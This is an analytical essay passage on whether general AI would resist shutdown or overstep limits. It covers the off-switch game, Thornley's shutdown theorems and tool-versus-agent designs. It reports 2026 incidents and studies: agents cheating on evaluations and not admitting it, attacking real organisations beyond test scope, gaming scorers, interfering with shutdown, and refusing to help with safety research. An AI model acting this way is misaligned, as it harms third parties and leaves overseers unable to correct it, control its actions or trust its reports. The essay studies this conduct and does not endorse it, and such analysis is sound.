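Even the bias towards preserving goals is disputed. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals, because an agent that has dropped a goal isn't failing to pursue any goal it has. This seems right about the agent after the change. But before an update, a robot that still wants coffee can foresee that the update will make it stop fetching coffee and so frustrate its present goal.

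One of Gallow's examples is close to Russell's. Sia's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or improving her own mind would delay the milk, so she does neither. This is a good answer to the more extreme parts of Omohundro's list, but not to Russell's point, because Sia can't deliver the milk if she is switched off. She therefore has a reason to stay on, but only until the milk arrives.

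### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues, including Russell, looked for a way to give a robot a reason not to disable its off switch. In their game, the robot's goal is to do what is best for a human, but it is uncertain what that is. It can switch itself off, act without giving the human a chance to stop it, or tell her its plan and let her decide whether to switch it off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. The robot doesn't know which, but she does. If it asks, she will allow the action when it's good and press the switch when it's bad:

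| Robot's choice | If the action is good (0.7) | If the action is bad (0.3) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let her decide | +10 | 0 | 0.7 × 10 = 7 |

Letting her decide is worth 3 more than acting at once, because it removes the 30 per cent chance of losing 10. The robot keeps its off switch because the switch helps it achieve its goal, whereas Omohundro used the same reasoning to conclude that a machine would resist being turned off.

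The benefit of asking disappears if the robot is certain. If it is sure that the action is worth +10, it learns nothing from her answer, and acting and asking are both worth 10. If she sometimes makes mistakes, the robot has a reason to bypass her. For example, if she wrongly presses the switch one time in ten, asking is worth only 9.

An unreliable human can remove the benefit of asking, even if the robot is uncertain. In the 70 per cent case, if she makes the right choice with probability q, whether the action is good or bad, asking is worth 0.7 × q × 10 − 0.3 × (1 − q) × 10 = 10q − 3. Acting without asking is worth 4, so asking is better only if q is above 0.7. If she is right 60 per cent of the time, asking is worth 3, and the robot does better to act.

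The two 0.7s match because, when the possible gain and loss are equal and the robot thinks the action is probably good, it should ask her only if the chance that she is right is higher than the chance that the action is good. A robot that is 99 per cent confident that the action is good should defer only to someone who is right more than 99 per cent of the time.

Sometimes people want a robot that won't let its user switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child a big red off switch. But an overconfident robot will treat a competent adult like the toddler, and people most need an off switch when a robot is confident and wrong. A robot also becomes more certain as it learns what its owner likes, so it benefits less from asking. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch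 Game* (2017) notes that a robot that is too unsure of what people want will defer readily but be too inefficient to be useful.

The game also assumes that the robot already wants what is best for the human. A robot that cares only about winning at chess would learn nothing about how to win from her decision to press the switch. So the off-switch game describes a way to design a robot that accepts shutdown, if developers can make it want what is best for the human and keep it suitably uncertain.

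### Thornley's shutdown problem

In 2015, Nate Soares and others tried to design an agent that doesn't care whether anybody switches it off. According to Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues, this approach could at best make a robot indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley explained why it is hard to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proved three theorems showing that agents that meet some seemingly harmless conditions will often try to influence whether the button is pressed, even when doing so leaves them worse off.

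Part of the difficulty is that designers can make a robot with consistent preferences indifferent to being switched off at only one level of success. Suppose the coffee robot is exactly indifferent between being switched off now and delivering 10 coffees today. To be useful, it must prefer delivering 11 coffees to 10, and 10 to 9. If its preferences are consistent, it must then prefer delivering 11 coffees to being off, and being off to delivering only 9. So it has a reason to block the off button on a busy day, and a reason to get someone to press it on a slow day.

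Thornley also found that patience makes the problem worse, because an agent that cares more about the distant future will give up more to influence the button. This matters for AGI, since patience is useful in long projects.

The theorems don't rule out a useful agent that leaves its shutdown button alone, because designers can give up one of the conditions. The coffee example assumes that, given any two outcomes, the robot either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Thornley proposes an agent that has preferences only between outcomes in which shutdown comes at the same time. It would prefer making 11 coffees by closing time to making 10, but would have no preference between being shut down at noon and being shut down at closing time. An extra coffee in the afternoon wouldn't create one, just as an extra $100 a year rarely settles whether someone should become a violinist or a judge. It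 is uncertain whether developers could train AGI to have such preferences and keep them.

### “AGI will resist” or “some systems would”

The argument from goals supports only the weaker claim that some goal-pursuing systems would resist. It applies to a system that knows shutdown or correction would frustrate its goal and gives too little weight to anything that would make it accept the interruption. AGI could be such a system, but it could also do every cognitive task and still be like the robot in the off-switch game, which pursues a goal and lets an informed person switch it off.

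A system doesn't have to be AGI to resist. Omohundro's robot only plays chess, and the agents in Turner's theorem might only move around a maze. Greater generality would make resistance more effective, because a system that understands people, contracts and computer networks can find more ways to avoid being switched off.

The weaker claim is still worrying because companies want AI that can finish long and difficult projects without help. If they reward systems for finishing no matter what gets in the way, they may well train the persistence that makes a system hard to shut down. They could also reward stopping on request, but they would have to do this deliberately and check that it worked.

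Testing for resistance is difficult because a system that resists only when it expects to gain will cooperate the rest of the time. Bostrom imagines an agent that calculates digits of pi and behaves well as long as cooperation gets it more digits. If it came to expect more digits from destroying humanity, its behaviour would change at once. Even many tests would reveal little about such an agent if resistance couldn't have succeeded in them, so a useful test has to make the agent believe that it would gain by resisting.

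## The view that generality does not require autonomy

An agent that pursues a goal for months may benefit from resisting shutdown, but a program that answers one question and stops would gain little from it. Some researchers therefore want AI that can work out anything a person can but acts only when someone asks. If they can build it, AGI does not have to be autonomous.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an early case that AGI need not be autonomous, which Gwern Branwen quotes in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores several routes and displays the best one, and has no reason to trick a driver who prefers another. He called such software a tool because it calculates which action would best achieve some result and shows the calculation to a person, whereas an agent carries out the action itself. He thought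 programmers could separate the calculation from the action in nearly all modern software, and that AGI could also work as a tool. DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* also treats autonomy separately, rating it on its own scale.

### Aguirre's three properties

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risks, defines AGI as the overlap of autonomy, generality and intelligence. He uses "intelligence" to mean competence at cognitive tasks. Full AGI has all three at or above the level of the top human experts. A system that could do every cognitive task but acted only on request would be AGI under the task definition but not full AGI under Aguirre's.

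Aguirre considers superhuman AI with all three properties "inherently uncontrollable". In Clearer Thinking's *AI* (2025), a podcast interview, he calls autonomy and control "almost antithetical", because control requires human input and an autonomous system works without it. Speed makes control harder still. For example, a system that thinks 1,000 times as fast as people might be designing a fusion reactor and need its owners to choose between 10 and 100 gigawatts. If they take ten minutes to reply, it could have done a week's work. Aguirre expects such a system to make many of these decisions itself, and after a few thousand of them its owners would hardly know what it was building.

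This is a good argument that control would take a lot of time and resources, but it doesn't show that the system would refuse to wait. Aguirre also writes that such AI would have goals of its own "by its very nature", a claim that needs a separate argument.

He proposes that companies build systems that lack at least one of the three properties, or that come with strong guarantees of control. DeepMind's AlphaGo, for example, is highly capable but plays only Go. A personal assistant could be general and autonomous as long as it wasn't very capable, and a highly capable general system could be passive and only answer questions. To encourage this, he would make developers of systems with all three properties strictly liable, so that they would pay for any harm even if they had been careful. Developers of other systems would face ordinary liability, which requires proof of fault. He would also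 cap the computing power that companies use to train and run AI.

Only the passive system is a test of whether generality requires autonomy, because AlphaGo is too narrow to be AGI and the assistant is too weak. Aguirre is also least sure about this example. He admits in a footnote that an extremely general and capable system may be easy to make autonomous. As remedies, he mentions training models that are poor at planning and building an "oracle" that avoids questions about what to do. Either would make a system somewhat less general, because people can plan and give advice.

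Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman takes a similar position on systems that surpass human ability. In a November 2025 essay published by Microsoft AI, he described a "humanist superintelligence" that would work on particular problems, such as medical diagnosis, within limits that people set. He contrasted it with an unbounded, highly autonomous system. His plan gives up some generality as well as autonomy, so its success would not show that a fully general system can do without autonomy.

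### Drexler's services

Generality could also come from many systems working together. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) describes "comprehensive AI services", a collection of systems that each do a bounded job and together cover every task people want done. Some of these systems might be agents, but Drexler regards agents as one kind of product among many.

The services include developing new services. If a client needs translations from Basque into Thai and no system can provide them, a development service could gather texts, train a translator, test it and hand it over. The translator stays as it is until the developers upgrade it. Development services can also build better development services, so AI could improve faster and faster without any system rewriting its own code. Drexler thinks this is an easier route to an intelligence explosion than building an agent that transforms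 itself.

A superhuman translator might draw on deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, but each job ends once the text is translated. Drexler uses Bostrom's orthogonality thesis to argue that even a superintelligent system could have a goal that takes two seconds to achieve. He thinks instrumental goals such as self-preservation mainly serve final goals that are open-ended and concern the indefinite future.

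A system with a short task may still resist being shut down. Russell's robot only has to fetch one cup of coffee, yet it has a reason to disable its off switch. However, a task that lasts two seconds leaves almost no time for anyone to interrupt it or for the system to respond. Drexler's argument is therefore convincing for translation but much less so for a two-year project, in which something has to coordinate the services and keep track of their purpose.

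Technology has also moved away from the specialised systems he described. A single language model now translates, writes code and answers medical questions, so a general system is easier to build than he suggested. He never claimed that the services would be safe, since they could help people build dangerous agents, and he wanted more research on preventing agent-like behaviour from emerging among them.

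### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, wants to keep goals out of the most intelligent part of the system. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains what it observes and estimates probabilities without trying to change the world. The paper proposes using it to help human scientists, check the actions that AI agents propose, and help design superintelligent AI more safely. The Scientist AI could predict what an agent would do without being an agent itself, much as a detective can predict a thief's next move without wanting to steal.

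*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that training language models on human writing and on people's approval can create "implicit agency", goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified. A chatbot could therefore have goals of a sort even if nobody lets it act.

Their design first separates claims from facts. If somebody wrote online that a herbal tea cures cancer, the data would record only that this person made the claim on a certain date. The system would then have to explain why they made it, which might be because the tea works or because they sell it.

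Next, training fits the system's probabilities to this fixed dataset. The effects of its predictions on the world never feed back into training. If developers rewarded a system for correct election forecasts, it might learn to publish forecasts that swing the vote, but Scientist AI's training would never reward that.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes a system that leaves any searches or other actions to separate code that people can audit. LawZero is the nonprofit that Bengio founded to build the system. A guardrail also compares the odds of a given harm if the system answers with the odds if it stays silent. Suppose the chance of harm is 1 per cent if the system stays silent and 5 per cent if it answers. Answering raises the odds about fivefold, so if the operators allow the odds to double at most, the guardrail withholds the answer.

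The 2026 paper contains a proof that, under certain assumptions, this kind of training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To get a harmful plan past the guardrail, the predictor would have to underestimate the harm in many answers in a coordinated way. For example, if a plan needed 20 such errors, and each had an independent 50 per cent chance of occurring, all 20 would occur together only about once in a million times. Training that rewarded successful deception could make the errors no longer independent, which is why Bengio and his colleagues insist that consequences never affect training.

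The proof doesn't cover honest mistakes or people who misuse the system. If the data contain no sign of some hazard, the predictor will miss it, and the guardrail will too because it relies on the same predictor.

By late 2026 Scientist AI was still mostly a design. LawZero launched in June 2025 with $30 million and just over a dozen researchers. Bengio planned to demonstrate the method first and then ask donors, governments or AI laboratories to pay for a version as large as the leading models, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. The July 2026 paper stated what the step that separates claims from facts must achieve, but it didn't provide a finished algorithm for it.

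That same month, LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the core components at scale. In September the Canadian and German governments committed C$300 million for the next phase, which includes more researchers and a dedicated computing facility in Canada (BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*). None of these announcements includes test results for a complete Scientist AI, so its accuracy and safety remain theoretical.

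It is also unclear whether Scientist AI would be AGI. The predictor estimates how likely statements are to be true, so writing a contract would require other code to propose drafts and run the predictor on each one. According to the 2025 paper, agency "would be required to perform many of the tasks that humans execute", but much of what people want from AI, including hypotheses and good experiments to test them, doesn't require it.

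### Why tools may turn into agents

Branwen thinks that people won't be satisfied with tools for long. Drivers, for instance, would rather be taken to their destination than given directions. A human who approves every step also limits how fast the work can go. If approval takes half the time of each trade at a trading firm, speeding up everything else can at most double the firm's speed, and a competitor that doesn't require human approval will win.

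The human may not even make the system safer. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs, strong players at first improved on the computer's choices. Branwen writes that by about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, and some were as trivial as a misclick.

Drexler answers that speed matters much more for some decisions than for others. He expects companies and armies to give AI control of tactical decisions, where reaction time matters. They have less reason to hand over strategic decisions, because the stakes are higher and people have more time and can evaluate the AI's advice. This seems right for a decision like whether to build a factory, but it is less reassuring about war, because thousands of quick tactical decisions can commit a country to a strategy that nobody chose.

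Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system learns faster if it can choose what to look at. For example, a medical trial that analyses its results as they come in can often stop after a fraction of the patients that a fixed plan would need. He adds that an agent can always choose to only answer questions, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool.

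But choosing the next experiment is a very limited kind of agency. Bengio and his colleagues propose deriving experiment designs from a predictor's probabilities and letting people decide whether to run them. Some of Branwen's other examples of useful "actions" are even more limited, such as a network choosing which part of an image to process. These actions don't require a system to have a goal that persists after it has answered the question.

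Even if Branwen is right that agents are both more profitable and more intelligent than tools, that only shows which systems people will build and prefer. AGI only has to match humans, so a tool could be less capable than the best agent and still do every cognitive task a human can.

A more troubling objection is that anybody can turn a good question-answering system into an agent. A short program sends it the question "What should I do next to make money?", carries out the answer, reports the result and sends the question again. No individual answer requires a lasting goal, but the program supplies one by repeating the question. Karnofsky found it reassuring that calculation and action are separate steps, but this also means that a programmer can turn a tool into an agent by changing only the second step. Bengio and his colleagues acknowledge that people could build their predictor into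 an agent too.

*Tools want to become agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that the tool itself might recommend being allowed to act. The post argues that if someone asks for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources they have, those resources include the AI, and the best plan may well be to let it act. A careful user could rule out such plans, but a user in a hurry might welcome them.

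Under both objections, a system can still be general without being autonomous, since somebody has to write the loop or follow the plan. The objections concern how long general systems will stay that way. A company that runs a model on its own computers can monitor customers who put it in a loop, but it can't monitor people who download a model it has published. Aguirre wants strong restrictions on what companies may release because users can probably remove any built-in safeguards.

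Training may also produce an agent that nobody intended. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs tend to become "more driven" as developers train them to be more effective. This is plausible for models rewarded for finishing long tasks, but it is a weaker objection to Scientist AI, whose training would include no such rewards. Nobody knows whether a system trained without them could become as capable as one trained with them.

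### Running a company for a year

Some tasks seem to require autonomy by definition. If one task is to run a company for a year without help, only a system that can act by itself for that long can do it. Aguirre expects full AGI to need no oversight even for such a task.

Someone who denies that generality requires autonomy can reply that thinking can be separated from the authority to act. A system could work out every price, hire and investment, and a human director could approve whatever it recommended. The system would then have done all the cognitive work, and whether it had also "run the company" would depend mostly on how that phrase is defined.

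The director's time limits how many decisions she can review, though. If the company makes 300 decisions a day and each takes her two minutes to read and approve, she needs ten hours a day. She would probably review the 30 most important in an hour and let the system go ahead with the rest, which would make it partly autonomous. If she signed all 300 without reading them, the system would be autonomous in practice.

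A good manager also notices things that nobody asked about. A system that responds only when prompted won't warn the director that the main supplier is about to go bankrupt. She could fix much of this by asking it every morning what she should worry about, but she wouldn't hear about a fire at lunchtime until the next day.

A system that never acts without approval would probably fail at some of the things people do, particularly those that need a fast or unprompted response. If the definition of AGI includes such tasks, that is a good reason to think AGI must be able to work autonomously. It doesn't follow that AGI must always work autonomously, or that it would choose the company's aims.

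### A drug trial with an adviser and with an agent

Branwen's example of a tool is an AI that picks out promising compounds and leaves doctors to run the trials. Aguirre expects full AGI to manage clinical trials itself, at several hospitals at once. Suppose a company has a new migraine drug to test and a general model that could do either job.

At first the company uses the model as an adviser. Staff ask it to design the trial, and it recommends giving 300 patients the drug and 300 a placebo. A statistician checks the plan, an ethics committee approves it and hospitals enrol the patients. Eight months later, a doctor asks the model about the latest blood tests. It reports signs of liver damage in nine patients on the drug and two on the placebo, and recommends a pause. The doctor takes this to the trial's safety board, which decides whether to pause the trial.

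The company then uses the same model as an agent in a second trial. Engineers run it in a loop with the standing goal of completing a valid trial within 30 months. They give it an email account, a budget and access to the trial's database. It recruits hospitals, orders supplies, schedules visits and writes the reports for the safety board. Eight months in, it finds the same liver results.

| | Adviser | Agent |
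|---|---|---|
| Goal | Answer the current question | Complete a valid trial within 30 months |
| Permissions | Read the files that staff provide | Send emails, spend money, enrol patients, edit the database |
| Effect of a pause on its goal | None | Could make it miss the deadline |
| Opportunities to resist | Give slanted advice | Delay or soften the report, record the liver damage as unrelated, enrol more patients before the board meets |

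The model's knowledge and reasoning are identical in both trials. The agent has a possible reason to hide the results and several ways to do so, but it won't necessarily hide them. If it gives enough weight to the patients' safety, or understands that a trial with hidden results isn't valid, it will report the liver damage at once.

The adviser isn't completely safe either. If its training rewarded answers that people liked, it might tell a hopeful company that the liver results were probably due to chance. This is the implicit agency that worries Bengio, and taking away the model's email account wouldn't prevent it. But other people can read the same blood tests, which the model can't change.

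The agent doesn't clearly save much time. Suppose the first trial took 36 months: 30 for recruiting and observing patients, four for planning and analysis, and two for waiting for human approval. An adviser that made the planning and analysis almost instant would cut the total to about 32 months. An agent that also needed no approval would cut it to about 30, roughly 6 per cent less. Branwen's trading firm could double its speed by removing people, but a trial would still have to wait for patients to be recruited and for their bodies to respond.

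The company could therefore let the agent do the scheduling and ordering, which take a lot of staff time and do little harm if they go wrong. It could send blood test results straight from the laboratory to the safety board, and not let the agent edit them or enrol patients while the board is meeting. The agent would still have a goal that lasts 30 months, but it would have far fewer ways to protect that goal from the people in charge.

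## Whether capable systems keep to their limits

In the summer of 2026, AI agents repeatedly overstepped the limits of security tests, and some acted against real organisations. Nobody has shown that any of these systems is AGI in the broad sense, so their behaviour can't settle what AGI would do. But the main views about AGI also imply something about how systems will behave as they become more capable, which people can begin to check.

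If Deutsch is right that a general mind must be free to disobey, we should expect systems that can do a wider range of tasks to question or refuse the aims people give them more often, even when nothing prevents them from doing the work. If resistance comes from pursuing goals, we should expect systems to keep those aims but overstep limits that get in the way. If autonomy is separable from generality, whether a system oversteps its limits should depend on its training and permissions, so two equally general systems could behave differently.

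Suppose an agent has to book a conference venue for at most £5,000, and the cheapest costs £6,000. Refusing to book anything because it decided the conference was pointless would fit Deutsch's prediction, while spending £6,000 without asking would fit the argument from goals. If agents overspent only after training that rewarded bookings, or only when nobody had to approve the payment, overspending would seem to have little to do with generality. The argument from goals could still be right, because training may be what makes a system pursue a goal past its limits.

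### Rule-breaking in AISI's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has them search for a hidden piece of text in a simulated computer network. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its capability evaluations. It defines cheating as any out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action taken to achieve the task's goal.

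AISI tested five models 475 times each, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026). GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1 per cent of its runs, or about 67 (The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*). Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6 per cent, or about 60, and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 per cent, or about 37.

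The tasks had clear rules and an intended solution, so ignorance of the rules is unlikely to explain all of the cheating. But a model that cheats to find the hidden text is still trying to do the task the tester gave it. When AISI questioned the models afterwards, they often failed to admit that they had cheated, and they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time.

A more serious case came to light a week later. AISI had told agents to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve text from the last one. It gave them internet access to download tools and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous activity. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. AISI found no evidence that anyone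 came to harm.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The gap between Mythos 5 and Sol looks like evidence that models with the same task and permissions can have quite different tendencies, but this evidence is weaker than it appears from the percentages because the nine Mythos runs weren't independent. A single agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort, and later agents used what it had left behind. The other five models also had only about nine runs each, and a model that overstepped in one run out of ten would have an almost 40 per cent chance of completing nine runs without a breach.

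According to AISI, the agents overstepped because they were trying to complete the task. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the permitted scope. This only partly fits the prediction that systems overstep when a limit blocks the task, because in some runs the agent overstepped even though it had the instructions needed to solve the task properly.

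The prompt also didn't explain how the agents were allowed to use the internet, although it listed the networks they could attack and several systems they couldn't (OpenAI, 2026). AISI had assumed that models with alignment training, which teaches them to act as people intend, wouldn't need to be told. AISI is also unsure when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world. In October it published a further study of why Mythos 5 had overstepped, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. The title suggests that AISI sees the model's own behaviour as part of the problem, alongside its own mistakes in setting up the test.

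### OpenAI's models

In an earlier incident, between 11 and 13 July, agents in one of OpenAI's security evaluations attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and published its findings in August 2026 as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*. About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been in contact with one another, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR found that they seemed to be motivated mainly by understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked, and less by stealing the answers.

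The agents apparently broke the rules to find out how the test was scored, which suggests that they still cared about doing well on it. This gives little support to the idea that they had rejected the test in favour of aims of their own. Their apparent motive fits the argument from goals, since knowing how the scorer works helps an agent to score well. It would also fit a fault in training, if earlier rewards had taught the agents to care more about scores than about the work the scores were meant to measure. The agents were also in contact with each other, so the 700 participants can't be counted as 700 separate decisions to break the rules.

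OpenAI then built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time and GPT-6 Astra did so 0 per cent of the time. OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks and found that Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour.

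AISI's results put the two models in the opposite order. Transformer reported that AISI had simulated the summer's incidents to see whether Astra would overstep while trying to solve a difficult security task. With OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, a pre-release version of Astra completed an attack on targets outside the exercise in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for Sol (The Next Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, September 2026). Everything in these runs was simulated, so no real organisation was at risk.

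Some of the difference may be due to ability, since a model has to both attempt an attack and succeed to complete it. If both models had attempted an attack in 40 per cent of runs, and Astra had succeeded in 73 per cent of its attempts and Sol in 16 per cent, the results would have been almost the same as those observed. In that case, Astra would be more dangerous than Sol but no less obedient.

Ability can't explain why Astra did so well on OpenAI's test, though. In a remark that Transformer quoted, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack, wasn't encouraged that particular kinds of misbehaviour had fallen from a high rate to nearly zero. He thought it suggested that OpenAI was "papering over specific problems" and leaving the underlying drives in place. A system corrected that way could do well on OpenAI's test and still exceed its limits elsewhere.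 OpenAI's and AISI's results fit his suspicion, but they would also differ if AISI's instructions about scope had been less clear than OpenAI's. Unclear instructions can't be the whole explanation, because Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* notes that Astra still went out of scope in a minority of AISI's runs when the limits were explicit.

Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because it too didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. So whatever OpenAI did to get Astra to zero on one test, it hadn't produced a model that reliably keeps to its limits.

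### What made the models stop

The best evidence about causes comes from Anthropic's study of four incidents, covering seven runs, in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security exercises. In every run, the prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. The prompts didn't specify which systems were in scope. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. This result can't be used as a failure rate, because very few of those transcripts can have involved a similar opportunity.

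Anthropic studied three of the incidents by restarting the models partway through, changing one thing each time and counting how often they carried on:

| Model | What Anthropic changed | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | No reminder about scope | Stopped in 0% of replays |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Reminder three turns before the action | Stopped in 40% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Reminder just before the action | Stopped in 90% |
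| Claude Opus 4.7 | Nothing | Accessed a real company's system in about 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Added evidence that the company was real | Accessed it in about 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Added a notice that access was not permitted | Accessed it in about 23%, mostly just to read |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Added a note from the operator prohibiting access | Accessed it in 0% |
| Internal research model | Offered a way to quit without penalty, as its target failed | Quit within four turns in 100% |

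Opus 4.7 seems to have misunderstood what it was allowed to do. It knew it had reached a real company, but the company had nearly the same name as the fictional one in the exercise, and the model assumed the organisers had arranged access. Proof that the company was real barely changed its behaviour, whereas a clear prohibition stopped it completely. It was still reckless, because it hardly ever considered whether it had permission.

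Misunderstanding is a poorer explanation of what Mythos 5 did. A reminder about scope worked less than half as often when it came three turns before an action as when it came immediately before, even though it contained the same information. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect, in which the model's own recent activity outweighs the instruction.

The model also misjudged evidence that it was able to interpret correctly. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence, one piece at a time, and the copies judged that 79 per cent of it probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so about only 1 per cent. It usually described the internet as part of the simulation, a belief that favoured finishing its task.

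In replays where Anthropic inserted a line stating that the target was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never continued with its original approach. In 22 per cent of them, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing, still pursuing the goal but within a limit it now recognised.

The internal research model always quit when Anthropic offered it the chance soon after its target failed, though a system that cared only about finding the hidden text would have gained nothing by quitting. When Anthropic made the same offer later, when the model had been considering whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns only 40 per cent of the time. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon an exercise that had become impossible, but the command didn't work because of a fault in Anthropic's software. The model tried seven more times during the run, and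 between attempts it broke into somebody else's systems. A working exit might have prevented the incident.

These replays are limited because they begin partway through runs that had already gone wrong, and another Claude model often had to simulate what happened next. Anthropic was also investigating its own products, although it has agreed to an independent investigation by METR.

### Weighing the explanations

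The incidents are better explained by the pursuit of an assigned goal than by a preference for independence. AISI concluded that its agents had acted to complete the exercise, and Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) calls this "genie behavior", presumably after the genies in stories who grant wishes in ways the wisher never intended.

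But pursuing a goal in this way differs somewhat from the calculated behaviour that Omohundro and Bostrom described. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment in which AISI's researchers tested the difference. They collected 628,653 samples from 23 models in 11 invented office situations. In one, an AI sorts a chief executive's messages and could leave out one that recommends discontinuing the AI. The researchers varied 12 features of the situations independently. Six, such as a threat to replace the AI, were strategic, meaning they should matter to an agent calculating how to reach its goals. The other six included general instructions about how to behave and the amount of irrelevant text.

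They then measured how much each group of features helped to predict unsanctioned behaviour. If S is the improvement in prediction from the strategic features alone, N the improvement from the others alone and T the improvement from all 12 together, the strategic share is:

(S − N + T) / 2T

For example, if S is 60, N is 50 and T is 100, the strategic share is 110/200, or 55 per cent. For most models the actual share was between 30 and 70 per cent, and on average it was slightly over half. The share didn't clearly rise or fall as models became more capable.

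Giving a model a goal, or putting its goal in conflict with what people wanted, had some of the largest effects. When either change made a clear difference, it increased unsanctioned behaviour in 92 per cent of cases. Whether the behaviour would achieve anything mattered little. Russell's coffee robot would have no reason to disable an off switch if doing so didn't keep it running, so this result is evidence against the idea that the models were carefully calculating consequences. But Järviniemi and colleagues warn that their cues about consequences were often subtle, and the models may have missed them.

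More capable models reacted more strongly to conflicts of goals, but this supports Deutsch less than it might seem to, because some of the strongest reactions were quite mild. In one situation, a user asked for an email opposing a purchase that was about to go ahead. The newest Claude models often asked for clarification instead of sending it, as a cautious employee might have done, and the study counted this as unsanctioned.

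Instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour, or to consult people before acting, also had large effects. The same model behaved differently depending on what people told it, which is consistent with autonomy being separable from generality. These figures cannot predict how often models misbehave in ordinary use, because the first versions of the tests produced almost no unsanctioned behaviour and the researchers had to change them until it appeared.

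Another AISI study provides the clearest sign of models questioning their aims. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) used four models as coding assistants in an AI laboratory and checked whether they sabotaged safety research. The researchers found no confirmed cases of sabotage, but two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, frequently refused to help with the research. The reasons these models gave included the direction of the work and their involvement in their own training.

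These refusals resemble those of Deutsch's pupil more than anything in the security tests does, because the models objected to the assignment itself. They objected openly, so people could overrule them or use another model. It is unclear whether the objections arose as the models became more general or because they were trained to be wary of such work, in which case the refusals were a form of compliance.

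Some models also interfered with attempts to shut them down in tests in 2025, as Järviniemi and colleagues recount. Critics replied that the instructions were unclear, since the models had also been told to finish a task and it wasn't obvious which order took priority. AISI similarly says that conflicting instructions or misunderstandings can often explain worrying behaviour. That explanation doesn't fit every test equally well. Lynch, a researcher who ran a different 2025 test in which models faced replacement, told Transformer that the models could always have accepted being replaced (*Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*).

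Faulty training rewards, which may teach a model to finish its task regardless of limits, are the hardest explanation to check. Anthropic looked for such a cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no definitive one. The bias appeared during training. If the rewards had been encouraging it, it would probably have become more common as training went on, but it didn't.

Changes in training do seem to help. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic credits its updated training environments for the improvement, and found in a separate experiment that adding alignment training reduced biased reasoning. This doesn't show that bad rewards caused the original problem, because a remedy can work without addressing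 the cause. But Mythos 5.1 was the most capable of the models Anthropic compared in its replays, so a more capable model evidently doesn't have to overstep its limits more often.

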